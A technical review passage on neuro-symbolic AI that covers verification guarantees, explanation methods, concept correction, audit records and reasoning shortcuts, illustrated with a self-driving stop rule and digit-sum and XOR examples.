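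The theorem assumes that the new image and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. This fails if the labelled images come from daytime driving and the car is driving at night. The extractor may then give true pedestrians low probabilities much more often, so the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation does not detect this. The assumption also fails if an attacker chooses the image. Bound propagation gives a result that holds for every image in the set, including rare and malicious ones, but not for any image outside it.

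Probabilistic verification bounds the chance of an unsafe output when inputs follow a stated probability distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this by subdividing the input space to find regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the chance of a safe output. The result depends on the distribution being accurate, which is easier to ensure for a sensor with known noise than for everything a camera might see on a road.

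### From the parts to the whole

Guarantees for the parts combine if one proof establishes what the next one assumes. Bounds on concept probabilities combine with K in this way, and so do conformal sets. A robustness guarantee for the extractor does not combine with a shield's guarantee in this way, because the shield's guarantee assumes correct facts and a robust extractor can be consistently wrong.

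A conformal guarantee is closer to what the shield needs, because it concerns correctness. Suppose the shield treats an action as safe only if it is safe for every kept combination of concepts. In each frame, the probability that the true combination is not among those kept is at most 5 per cent. But if the car makes ten decisions a second, these risks add up to 100 per cent in two seconds, which makes the bound useless. To keep the total below 1 per cent for an hour, engineers would need an error rate of about one in 3.6 million per decision, and at least that many labelled images. The real risk may be much lower, since errors in consecutive frames often have the same cause, but the engineers would have to prove that separately.

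Connecting the parts can also invalidate an assumption that was true before. If human drivers collected the labelled images, they show the road as people approach it. A shielded car may brake earlier, keep a greater distance and wait longer at junctions, so its camera records different scenes and the conformal guarantee may no longer hold. Recalibrating with images from the shielded car would help until the shield changes again. Marra and colleagues call for research that formalises such interactions between neural models, symbolic tools and the surrounding software.

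## How is an explanation produced when neural and symbolic components interact?

Engineers can combine explanations of the parts, as they can combine guarantees, but the explanations fit together less well. In the driving example, a complete answer to "why did the car stop?" has to explain both how the network produced probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and how the rules combined them into a P(stop) of 0.92. Exact explanations take little computation for a few simple rules. For the network, engineers usually have to choose between a quick approximation and a slow proof.

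### Proofs and most probable explanations

The most direct explanation of a conclusion is a proof, which lists the facts and rules that lead to it. A program can find one by working backwards. It starts from "stop", looks for a rule that ends in "stop", and checks whether the facts satisfy the rule's condition. De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, illustrate this with an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, which has the same structure as the driving rule. If the facts include a burglary but no earthquake, the program tries the earthquake rule, fails, and succeeds with the burglary rule. For the dashcam image, the result is

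stop, because K requires the car to stop if there is a red light, and there is a red light (0.9)

This explanation is faithful to the rules because every step follows from K. It only partly explains the figure 0.92, because the inference layer also counts the case with a pedestrian and no red light.

A program can rank several proofs by probability. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts that, together with the rules, entails the conclusion. Its probability is the chance that all those facts are true. Here the most probable proof uses only the red light and has a probability of 0.9, while the proof through the pedestrian has a probability of 0.2.

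De Raedt and Kimmig distinguish the best proof from the most probable explanation, which is the most likely complete combination of facts given the conclusion. In the driving example, the most probable explanation is a red light and no pedestrian. Its probability is 0.72, which is 78 per cent of the conclusion's probability of 0.92. The best proof has a higher probability, 0.9, because it includes only the red light and leaves open whether there is a pedestrian.

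The most probable explanation is therefore sensitive to irrelevant facts. If it also has to include whether the light is green, which had a probability of 0.1, the probability of the best combination falls to 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.65, or 70 per cent of the total, although the decision is the same. In the alarm example, two neighbours, Mary and John, may hear the alarm and call. Given that Mary calls, the most probable explanation is that there was an earthquake and no burglary, and that John did not hear the alarm. This accounts for only 39 per cent of the probability, but the figure would be 64 per cent without the detail about John. With thirty concepts, even the best combination could be very unlikely.

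Any single explanation can also misrepresent a decision that rests on several uncertain detections. If a car stops for either a red light or a pedestrian, and each has an independent probability of 0.4, P(stop) is 0.64 and the car stops. "Red light only" and "pedestrian only" each have a probability of 0.24, so each accounts for just 37.5 per cent of P(stop). An accurate explanation would be that at least one of the two is probably present.

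### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Formal explainability uses solvers to find explanations with provable properties. Its basic tool is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are. For the inference layer, the inputs are the concepts. "Red light" alone is a sufficient reason for "stop", because K requires the car to stop whether or not there is a pedestrian. "Go" needs two facts, "no red light" and "no pedestrian", because if either is left out, the output could be "stop".

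*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds such reasons by looking for contradictions. In the driving example, the solver would assume that the output is "go" and combine this with K and the concept values "red light", "no pedestrian" and "no green light". These statements contradict one another. The contradiction remains if the solver drops "no pedestrian" and "no green light", but disappears if it drops "red light", so "red light" is the reason.

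If the image contains both a red light and a pedestrian, either is a sufficient reason for the car to stop. A program that returns only one reason, such as the red light, gives a correct explanation, but the reader may wrongly conclude that the car would have gone if the light had been green.

Abductive explanations treat concepts as definite, but they can be extended to probabilities. A red light with probability 0.9 is still a sufficient reason, because it keeps P(stop) at 0.9 or above. When both concepts have probability 0.4, neither is sufficient alone, because P(stop) would drop to 0.4 if the other's probability were 0. The sufficient reason then has to include both, so it handles two low-probability concepts better than a single most probable explanation does.

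A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different output. Here it is "if there had been no red light, the car would have gone". In terms of probabilities, the car stops as long as P(stop) is above 0.5, so the red light probability would have had to fall from 0.9 to 0.375:

1 − (1 − 0.375) × 0.8 = 0.5

This describes how the inference layer would respond to a different concept value, but it does not predict what the car would do if someone switched off the light, because the new image might also change the pedestrian probability.

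All these explanations describe the symbolic step exactly, but they would do so even if the "red light" concept responded to something other than a red light. Marconato and colleagues treat this problem as central.

### Explaining the extractor

Engineers often explain why the extractor output 0.9 with attribution methods, which score each pixel or region of the image by its contribution. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on variations of the image. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the output fairly among the input's parts. Suppose two regions matter, the lamp of the traffic light and the brake lights of the car ahead, and engineers measure the red light probability with each region visible or hidden.

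| Visible regions | Probability of a red light |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| brake lights only | 0.3 |
| lamp only | 0.8 |
| both | 0.9 |

The lamp adds 0.7 if the engineers reveal it first and 0.6 if they reveal it second, so its score is the average, 0.65. The brake lights add 0.2 if revealed first and 0.1 if revealed second, so their score is 0.15. The two scores and the starting value of 0.1 add up to 0.9.

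These scores are faithful to the extractor's outputs on four versions of the image, but they do not describe the calculation inside the network. They also depend on how the engineers hide a region, because covering it with a grey rectangle and blurring it can produce different outputs. Guo and colleagues call this a fidelity gap and argue that in high-stakes settings, an approximation that obscures the true decision boundary is legally insufficient. This standard is stricter than the wording of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Attribution can still expose a fault. For example, if the brake lights had scored 0.65, the engineers would have good reason to distrust the concept.

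Prototype networks build part of the explanation into the calculation. They compare regions of a new image with stored examples from training and compute the concept's score from the similarities. The explanation consists of the matching examples, such as three earlier pictures of a lit red lamp. It is faithful to the final step, which uses those similarities. But the network measures similarity using its own learned features, so a person looking at two matching regions may not be able to tell why they matched.

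Formal methods offer a stronger kind of explanation, a set of pixels sufficient for the concept. If those pixels keep their values, the extractor reports a red light whatever the other pixels are. A program can find such a set by freeing pixels one at a time and using a verifier, such as Marabou, to check whether any values of the freed pixels would change the answer. If so, it fixes the last pixel at its original value again. Engineers can also limit each freed pixel to changes of at most ε, which usually allows a smaller set but weakens the guarantee.

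Absences are harder to explain this way. For "no red light" or "no pedestrian", the fixed pixels must ensure that no change to the rest of the image makes the extractor detect one. If a large enough part of the road were free to vary, some choice of pixel values would probably show a pedestrian there. A sufficient explanation of "go" is therefore likely to cover much of the image, unless the engineers keep ε small.

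### From the output back to the pixels

Paul and colleagues explain the two layers together by working backwards from the output. They first find a sufficient reason for the symbolic decision, then explain only the neural predictions that appear in it. In one of their examples, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is larger. The first digits, 0 and 1, are sufficient for the decision, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second is at least 4. The method discards the other four digit images and looks for pixels in the remaining two that are sufficient for the neural predictions.

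Another task is to find the shortest path across a 5-by-5 Pacman grid that avoids eight ghosts. To explain why the path has at least a certain length, a program can remove the ghosts one at a time. If removing a ghost does not shorten the shortest path, that ghost is not part of the reason.

Paul and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SHAP on these tasks and on one where a system reads ten handwritten zeros and ones and decides whether they match a pattern. The table gives the average share of pixels in each explanation and the average time to compute it.

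| Method | Pattern: pixels (%) | Pattern: time | Pacman: pixels (%) | Pacman: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, sufficient for any change to other pixels | 18.1 | 2 min 42 s | 16.2 | 8 min 13 s |
| Two layers, sufficient for limited changes | 9.5 | 2 min 18 s | 10.3 | 10 min 4 s |
| Two layers, SHAP for the network | 20.0 | 1 s | 17.3 | 1 s |
| SHAP for the whole neuro-symbolic system | 5.5 | 25 min 53 s | 4.6 | 20 h 46 min |
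| SHAP for a purely neural system | 57.1 | 10 s | 70.4 | 5 min 14 s |

The two-layer approach's main advantage is that it excludes irrelevant inputs. On average, its explanations involved 31 per cent of the digit images and about four of the 25 Pacman cells, whereas both kinds of ordinary SHAP explanation were spread over all the images and cells. SHAP for the whole neuro-symbolic system produced the smallest explanations, but Paul and colleagues found that they made no sense, so size is a poor measure of quality. The size of a SHAP explanation also depends partly on which scores someone decides are high enough to count.

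Paul and colleagues judged the quality of explanations by looking at examples, which risks confusing a plausible explanation with a faithful one. On one string of digits, the explanation for the purely neural system concentrated on the first and last digits, although the first was irrelevant to the pattern. They count this against the explanation. But the network may really have relied on the first digit, in which case the explanation was faithful and revealed a flaw in the network.

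Minimal explanations are not unique. If the program releases pixels from the top of an image to the bottom, the remaining pixels tend to be near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore released pixels near the edges and dark pixels first, to concentrate the explanations on the bright strokes of the digits. The proof guarantees that the chosen pixels are sufficient, but the order of release partly determines whether they look meaningful.

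The symbolic component also made the proofs feasible. Because the rules did the reasoning, the network for digits needed only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The purely neural systems were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. They were also less accurate, with 96.7 per cent against 99.8 on the pattern task and 89.2 against 100 on Pacman. Extractors for camera images are far larger than the networks tested here, so the times in the table are a poor guide to how long a formal explanation would take for a car.

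The driving example also violates Paul and colleagues' assumption that each neural prediction has its own input, because the extractor finds red lights and pedestrians in the same image. Pixels that are sufficient for "red light" would still be sufficient for "stop", but they might no longer be a minimal set, because a smaller set could guarantee that the extractor detects a red light or a pedestrian without determining which.

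### Correcting a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts human-defined concepts, and the model then computes its output from those concepts alone. Developers train the network on examples with labelled concepts. The common neuro-symbolic design uses K for the final step, whereas a concept bottleneck model often uses a formula learned from data. Marra and colleagues point out that the concepts in a neuro-symbolic system can act as the same kind of bottleneck, so a person can correct a concept and see how the output changes. Developers can also use such corrections to train the network not to repeat its mistakes.

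The table shows what a person who corrects one concept would see in three cases from the driving example.

| What the image shows | Red light, pedestrian | Correction | P(stop) before | P(stop) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light, no pedestrian | 0.9, 0.2 | set pedestrian to 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| pedestrian in poor light | 0.1, 0.1 | set pedestrian to 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| pedestrian, no traffic light | 0.9, 0.2 | set red light to 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

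The correction in the first row is accurate but makes almost no difference. If people have time to check only a few concepts, the system should present the ones that could change the decision, in this case the red light.

In the last row, an accurate correction makes the car less safe. The car stopped only because the extractor wrongly detected a red light, so if someone corrects that error but not the missed pedestrian, the car will drive towards the pedestrian. A sensible interface would have the user check the pedestrian concept before it applies the red-light correction.

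An intervention is a good test of whether an explanation is faithful to the final step, because a person can change the stated reason and check whether the output responds as expected. It is less useful as a safety measure in a moving car, where nobody has time to edit concepts. It works better when there is more time, such as when a doctor reviews a diagnosis or engineers analyse a recording after an accident.

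Labelling is the main burden. Marra and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models usually need concept labels, which many neuro-symbolic systems do not require. Label-free versions use pretrained vision-language models to connect a network's internal representations to named concepts, but they may inherit those models' errors about what the names mean. Corrections also require concepts that people understand and can act on. A person can tell at a glance whether a pedestrian is present, but probably not whether a lane is "moderately obstructed".

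### Rules extracted from a trained network

Developers can also start with a trained network and look for rules that reproduce its behaviour. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe how Finzel and colleagues do this for networks that classify graphs. An attribution tool scores each part of a graph by its importance to the network's output. One program turns the graphs and scores into logical facts, and another learns rules from them. The rules are readable, but each stage can introduce errors.

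The usual measure of such rules is their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same output as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy because rules that reproduce the network's mistakes have higher fidelity than rules that avoid them.

A high fidelity score can be misleading. Suppose a driving network outputs "go" on 9,500 of 10,000 images and "stop" on the other 500. The rule "always go" then has a fidelity of 95 per cent but explains nothing. A better set of rules might agree with the network on 9,400 of the "go" images and 450 of the "stop" images. Its fidelity is 98.5 per cent overall but only 90 per cent on the stops, which are the decisions people are most likely to ask about. Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately for each output. Even then, the rules can reach the same output as the network for a different reason, and high fidelity on the tested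 images doesn't guarantee that the rules will agree with the network on a new one.

Some researchers make the network easier to translate into rules. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, review several attempts, including a training method that leaves fewer parts of an image network active at once, so that rules can approximate its predictions more easily. They also describe work by Cucala and colleagues on models for knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about how things are related. These models always produce the same result as a set of symbolic rules, so the rules are faithful to the models by design. But their input is already symbolic, so they don't solve the problem of turning a camera image into concepts.

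### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful without helping the reader. The evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed, and most of it does not come from neuro-symbolic systems. In studies that Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite, explanations can help novices work with an AI system but do not necessarily help experts. Joint decisions by people and AI can be quicker but less accurate when the system provides explanations. Explanations that aren't particularly useful can still make people accept a system more readily, which encourages overreliance.

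Having a person make the final decision doesn't reliably solve this. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* reports an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and more likely when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. The analysis covers collaboration in general, so it doesn't show that explanations caused the losses, but it does undermine the assumption that people who see a system's output will catch its errors.

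The driving example suggests that an explanation can expose some errors but not others. If the car stops for a pedestrian but the explanation is "red light", anyone who looks at the image can see that the reason is wrong, which the output alone would not reveal. But if the extractor misses a pedestrian in poor light, the explanation "go, because there is no red light and no pedestrian" gives the reader no new clue, and may even reassure readers who have also missed the pedestrian.

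The benefit is clearer after an accident. If the record shows a pedestrian probability of 0.1, engineers know that the extractor missed the person and that K worked as intended. The record helps them find the fault even if it doesn't increase anyone's trust in the system.

To test whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a system, researchers would need to show participants both right and wrong decisions by the system, with and without explanations, and count how often participants accept the wrong ones and reject the right ones. Asking participants whether an explanation is clear or convincing would not detect overreliance.

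### How much researchers study explanations

Such tests are rare in neuro-symbolic research. Michel--Délétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 that used neuro-symbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy. Of these, 52 focused on interpretability, one on fairness and one on safety. They cite only five papers with user studies, and those studies followed no common standard. They also found that researchers did not often assess whether explanations matched how the system actually made decisions.

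The reviewers selected the 54 papers because trustworthiness was a central aim in each, so the papers do not represent the whole field. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) cites a broader review by Colelough and Regli of 167 publications from 2020 to 2024. Only 28 per cent of those publications dealt with explainability, while 63 per cent dealt with learning and inference.

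Zhang and Sheng graded 191 neuro-symbolic studies, published up to February 2024, by how readable they considered the systems.

| Explainability | Studies |
|---|---|
| low | 74 |
| medium-low | 110 |
| medium | 3 |
| medium-high | 1 |
| high | 3 |

Zhang and Sheng gave 96 per cent of the studies one of the two lowest grades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neuro-symbolic systems are explainable by design. But they used their own scheme, which assesses whether people can read the decision process and the representation that connects the network to the logic, and they did not test whether people understood the systems. One system got a low grade because a neural network extracted its concepts, even though it used explicit rules to make predictions. By that standard, the driving system would probably also get a low grade, although its rule fits in one sentence.

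All three systems that Zhang and Sheng rated high use logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to part of a logical formula. They gave only a medium rating to another system that combined such a network with deep models that extracted features from text. Their results therefore support the narrower conclusion that neuro-symbolic systems are easiest to explain when they don't have to extract their symbols from raw data.

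### Audit records that label their own fidelity

A reader who sees a proof and an attribution side by side may assume both are equally reliable. Rombach and colleagues propose audit records that separate the layers and state how faithful each part is. Their setting is quality management in drug manufacturing, where a language model might classify a contamination report as minor, major or critical, and a critical classification triggers a mandatory notification.

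An auditor would want to know why the system performed a step when it did, what evidence the model used, and whether the result met the formal constraints. The process rules explain the timing, and a validation log records whether the constraints were met. For the evidence, the auditor has to rely on attributions and the model's written reasoning, which may not describe its actual computation. The record would therefore mark the explanations of timing and constraints as structurally guaranteed and the explanation of evidence as a best-effort account.

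For the driving example, such a record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Content | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| constraint check | "stop" obeys K | exact, given the concept values |
| proof | red light (0.9), so stop | exact for the rules |
| sufficient reason | "red light" alone | proved for every value of the other concepts |
| attribution | lamp 0.65, brake lights 0.15 | approximate, measured on altered images |
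| concept accuracy | error rate for "red light" on labelled images | tested, not proved |

The last row goes beyond the auditor's questions in the proposal, which are about how the system reached its decision. Without that row, every label in a record could be accurate and a reader still couldn't tell how often the extractor reports a red light that isn't there.

Rombach and colleagues present the idea as a research direction and have not demonstrated it in practice. Researchers would have to build such records and find out whether auditors consider the labels or simply trust a decision more because its explanation is longer.

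## Why can a correct, rule-abiding answer come with a false explanation?

The car was right to stop for the pedestrian, but it stopped because the extractor wrongly detected a red light. Its explanation therefore described the computation accurately but gave a false account of the road. A single mistake of this kind could happen by chance, whereas a reasoning shortcut is systematic. The extractor has learned a wrong meaning for a concept, and that meaning still produces correct outputs in training.

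Suppose the extractor reports a red light whenever an image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The table shows the effect on a car that follows K and on an ambulance in an emergency, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Extractor reports | Car | Ambulance | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
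| red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| both | red light | stop | go | stop |

The car's decision is right in every row, although its explanation is wrong whenever there is a pedestrian, but the ambulance drives at pedestrians. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how much can depend on what the concepts mean. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that fits the training outputs as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Training longer on the same outputs therefore may not remove it.

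### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts don't make a system unusable. A system with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without. It also obeys K just as strictly, because the inference layer derives a permitted output from whatever concepts it receives. The shortcut does no harm if a manufacturer only uses the car with the original rule, on roads like those in the training data, and nobody relies on the car's explanations.

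This reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up most of what distinguishes a neuro-symbolic system from an accurate neural network with a filter on its outputs. Readable explanations, user corrections, proofs about "pedestrian" and reuse of the concept all depend on its meaning. For an example of reuse, suppose engineers later add the concept "stop sign", with a rule that the car must stop at one. Marconato and colleagues warn that the extractor may learn to equate stop signs with the already corrupted concept "red light". The car would still stop, but the error would spread to another explanation.

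### Counting the wrong readings

Suppose a system has to learn to read handwritten digits from pairs labeled only with their sums, and it has two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The system could read every digit correctly. It could also learn a shortcut, reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Shown a 2 and a 4, it would then answer 7 instead of 6.

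Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and six add up to 5. So 60 readings fit both examples, and 59 of them are wrong.

The general method is to ignore the images and compare concepts with concepts. Write c* for the true combination of concept values in an image and α(c*) for the combination that the extractor reports. The function α is called a concept remapping. In the driving example, the shortcut's α turns "pedestrian, no red light" into "red light, no pedestrian". Write β(c) for the output that K assigns to a combination c. Then

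number of shortcuts = (number of remappings α with β(α(c*)) = β(c*) for every c* in the training data) − 1

The formula counts every remapping that leaves all the training outputs correct, then subtracts the true one.

A standard example is XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the training data include all four combinations, the extractor has these options.

| True bits | Correct output | Bits the extractor can report |
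|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 remappings. Each row has two options that preserve its output, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings preserve every output. One of these is the correct mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. One shortcut reports 0, 0 for both 0, 0 and 1, 1, so its reports don't distinguish the two.

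The number of shortcuts falls sharply, to one, if the same one-bit extractor reads each bit separately. It can only report the bit as it is, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two options make the reported bits equal, so the output is always 0, which is wrong for the input 0, 1. Flipping is the remaining shortcut, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

The driving rule allows far more. With the three concepts "red light", "pedestrian" and "green light", there are eight combinations. Two of them let the car go and six require it to stop, so the number of remappings that preserve every output is

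2² × 6⁶ = 186,624

All but one of these solutions are shortcuts. Many of the shortcuts are strange, such as one that reports pedestrians correctly only when the light is green, and a network may be unlikely to learn them. The count shows how many wrong solutions are available to training, but not how likely training is to find one.

### When more data helps

The formula depends on which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, but not on how often they occur. A million more images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would leave all 59 wrong readings of the digits in place. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would remove them all. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the system to read 5 as 5. The sums 4 + 5 and 5 + 3 then determine 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 determines 2.

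The counts for XOR and the driving rule already assume that every combination occurs, so there are no new ones to add. The ambiguity comes from the rules, which give several combinations the same output. Marconato and colleagues review a proof that in such cases even unlimited data does not determine the concepts if the extractor is flexible enough.

Weaker feedback makes the problem worse. Marra and colleagues describe a system that is shown three digits and told only that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every digit as 0.

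So far, each remapping has reported one definite combination. An extractor can also mix shortcuts. For an image with a red light, it might give a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". Both require the car to stop, so P(stop) is still 1. Mixtures like this are infinitely numerous, which would make counting pointless if they could arise on their own. A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues set out in the overview, gives conditions under which they can't. It assumes that:

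- the true concepts contain everything needed to determine the output, and K is the rule that produced the training outputs;
- each image has one definite combination of true concept values;
- K assigns one output to each combination;
- splitting probability between two combinations with different outputs always makes the most probable output less probable than certainty about one of them would.

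The last condition is called extremality, and the formula for p(y | x; K) satisfies it. For example, if an extractor splits its probability equally between "red light only" and "neither", P(stop) is 0.5, whereas certainty about either would give one output a probability of 1.

Under these assumptions, if there are no definite shortcuts, any system that fits the training outputs as well as possible has learned the true concepts. This is an identifiability theorem, which establishes when the data single out one solution. It is useful because engineers only have to eliminate a finite number of shortcuts. But it describes a perfect fit to unlimited data, which real training only approximates. An image in thick fog may also have no definite true concepts to recover.

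A result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth covers models that fit the outputs imperfectly, in a narrower setting where one extractor reads each of k inputs separately. It requires that when all k inputs have the same value, different values give different outputs. Digit addition meets this condition, since two 3s give 6 and two 4s give 8, but XOR fails it because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. Where the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the kth root of the output error. With two digits, an output error of 1 in 10,000 could accompany a concept error of around 1 in 100, depending on the constant. Accurate outputs are therefore evidence of accurate concepts in this setting, but that evidence weakens quickly as k grows.

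### What the experiments found

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that networks learned shortcuts even when the training data included every combination of inputs. They trained networks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on a three-bit version of XOR and on sums of two handwritten digits. For each method, they collected 30 runs that fitted the outputs almost perfectly. On XOR, all of the runs learned a shortcut. On digit sums, 96.7 per cent did so with DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent with the semantic loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks.

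When the researchers made the extractor read each bit or digit separately, every share fell to zero. The formula predicts this if the same extractor reads every input. Flipping all three bits changes whether their sum is odd or even, so the only shortcut that remained possible with two bits does not work with three.

Reading the digits separately was not enough when some combinations were missing from the training data. In a harder test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. An extractor could then swap even and odd digits and keep the sums correct. For example, reading 4 as 5 and 8 as 7 still gives 12. The table shows F1 scores for the outputs and, after the slash, for the concepts. F1 combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 100.

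| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| outputs only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| with reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| with an entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| with concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| with concept labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
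| with all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Reconstruction trains the system to recreate the image from the concepts it extracts. The entropy term here rewards the extractor for using all the concept values about equally often. It differs from the entropy term used with the semantic probabilistic layer's competitors, which pushed networks toward confident predictions.

A concept score near zero is worse than random guessing, which would be right about one time in ten with ten digits. The extractors had learned to tell digits apart but mislabelled nearly all of them. No remedy worked reliably alone, and a combination that worked well for one method could work badly for another. The researchers had also chosen training settings by output accuracy, a common practice that does not favour good concepts.

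On real dashcam images, the difference was smaller but still large. The full BDD-OIA task has 21 concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog for this task because it guarantees compliance with the rules.

| Training | Output score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| outputs only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| outputs and entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
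| outputs and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| outputs, concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The best comparison for 39.4 is about 60, the score with concept labels, rather than 100, because some of these concepts are hard to recognise in a photograph. Even so, the system trained only on outputs had the worst concept score in the table and nearly the best output score. Anyone who selected a system by its driving decisions would have preferred it to every version trained with concept labels.

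Later comparisons have used rsbench, a 2024 suite of tasks in which shortcuts are known to occur. It includes arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, and tools for evaluating concepts as well as outputs. One of its measures is concept collapse, the share of possible combinations that the extractor never reports. With only "red light" and "pedestrian" as concepts, the extractor in the ambulance table reports two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. An extractor that swapped the two concepts would report all four and get a collapse of 0, despite being wrong about every lone pedestrian. A low score therefore does not rule out a shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) says that reconstruction and entropy terms can help in limited settings but fail in harder ones such as those in rsbench.

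### When the system learns the rules too

All of this assumes that K is given and correct. Some systems, including many concept bottleneck models, learn the rules along with the concepts, so an error in the rules can compensate for an error in the concepts. Suppose the extractor reports "red light" exactly when there isn't one, and the system learns that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or no "red light". Every output is correct, but the concept and the rule are both false. With the original K, the same extractor would immediately produce wrong outputs.

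Bortolotti and colleagues called these joint reasoning shortcuts in 2025. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) summarises the result that reducing the number of definite joint shortcuts to zero provably prevents all joint shortcuts. This extends the earlier theorem, but zero is harder to reach because training has more freedom.

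If a system learns its own concepts, people can name them afterwards by comparing its predictions with a few labelled images. This works for the inverted "red light", because someone can rename it "no red light" and correct the rule to match. It fails if the extractor has merged two concepts, such as a pedestrian and a red light, because the system then reports both in the same way and renaming cannot separate them.

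### What the remedies cost

The counting formula also shows how much a remedy could achieve. The table applies it to the three-concept driving example, assuming that every combination the rules permit occurs in the training data and that training satisfies each added requirement perfectly. The last column gives the BDD-OIA results from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues.

| Remedy | Main cost | Shortcuts left in the driving example | Removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA? |
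|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 186,623 | no |
| label every concept in every combination | labelling | 0 | no |
| add "never both red and green" to K | expert time | 1,023 | not tested |
| also train on the ambulance's decisions | a second set of outputs | 4,095 | not tested |
| prototypes | a few labels per concept | 0, if concepts form clear clusters | no |
| reconstruction | a second network | 1,439 | not tested |
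| read each concept separately | isolating objects in the image | 3 | not tested |

None of the strategies that researchers had tested on BDD-OIA, including an entropy term and abductive learning, removed all the shortcuts. In abductive learning, a program works out concept values that would explain the correct output and trains the extractor on them.

**Concept supervision** is the most direct remedy. If people label every concept, the extractor is penalised for calling a pedestrian a red light. However, guaranteeing correct concepts requires labels for every combination, because a flexible extractor can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA allow about 2.1 million combinations before rules exclude any. The labels must also be correct. In the 2023 experiments, concept supervision failed to fix the concepts for turning left because annotators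 had marked many of them as absent when they were present. A large pretrained model can supply labels more cheaply, but those labels will include the model's errors.

**Added rules** need no extra labels. If K includes the rule that a light cannot be both red and green, an extractor that recognises green lights correctly can no longer report a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. This rule removes more than 99 per cent of the shortcuts in the table, as long as the data contain such images. One of the remaining shortcuts is to recognise pedestrians correctly when there is a green light and call them red lights otherwise. Sometimes there is no rule to add. In the digit problem, K already defines addition completely, and changing it would change the task.

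**Using several tasks at once** has a similar effect, since the concepts must satisfy the rules of all the tasks. The choice of tasks matters more than their number. For the two digit sums, also asking whether the first digit is larger reduces the 60 readings to 15. Asking for the product instead reduces them to 4. Swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products, contrary to Marconato and colleagues' claim that only the correct reading survives both. Asking all three questions leaves only the correct reading.

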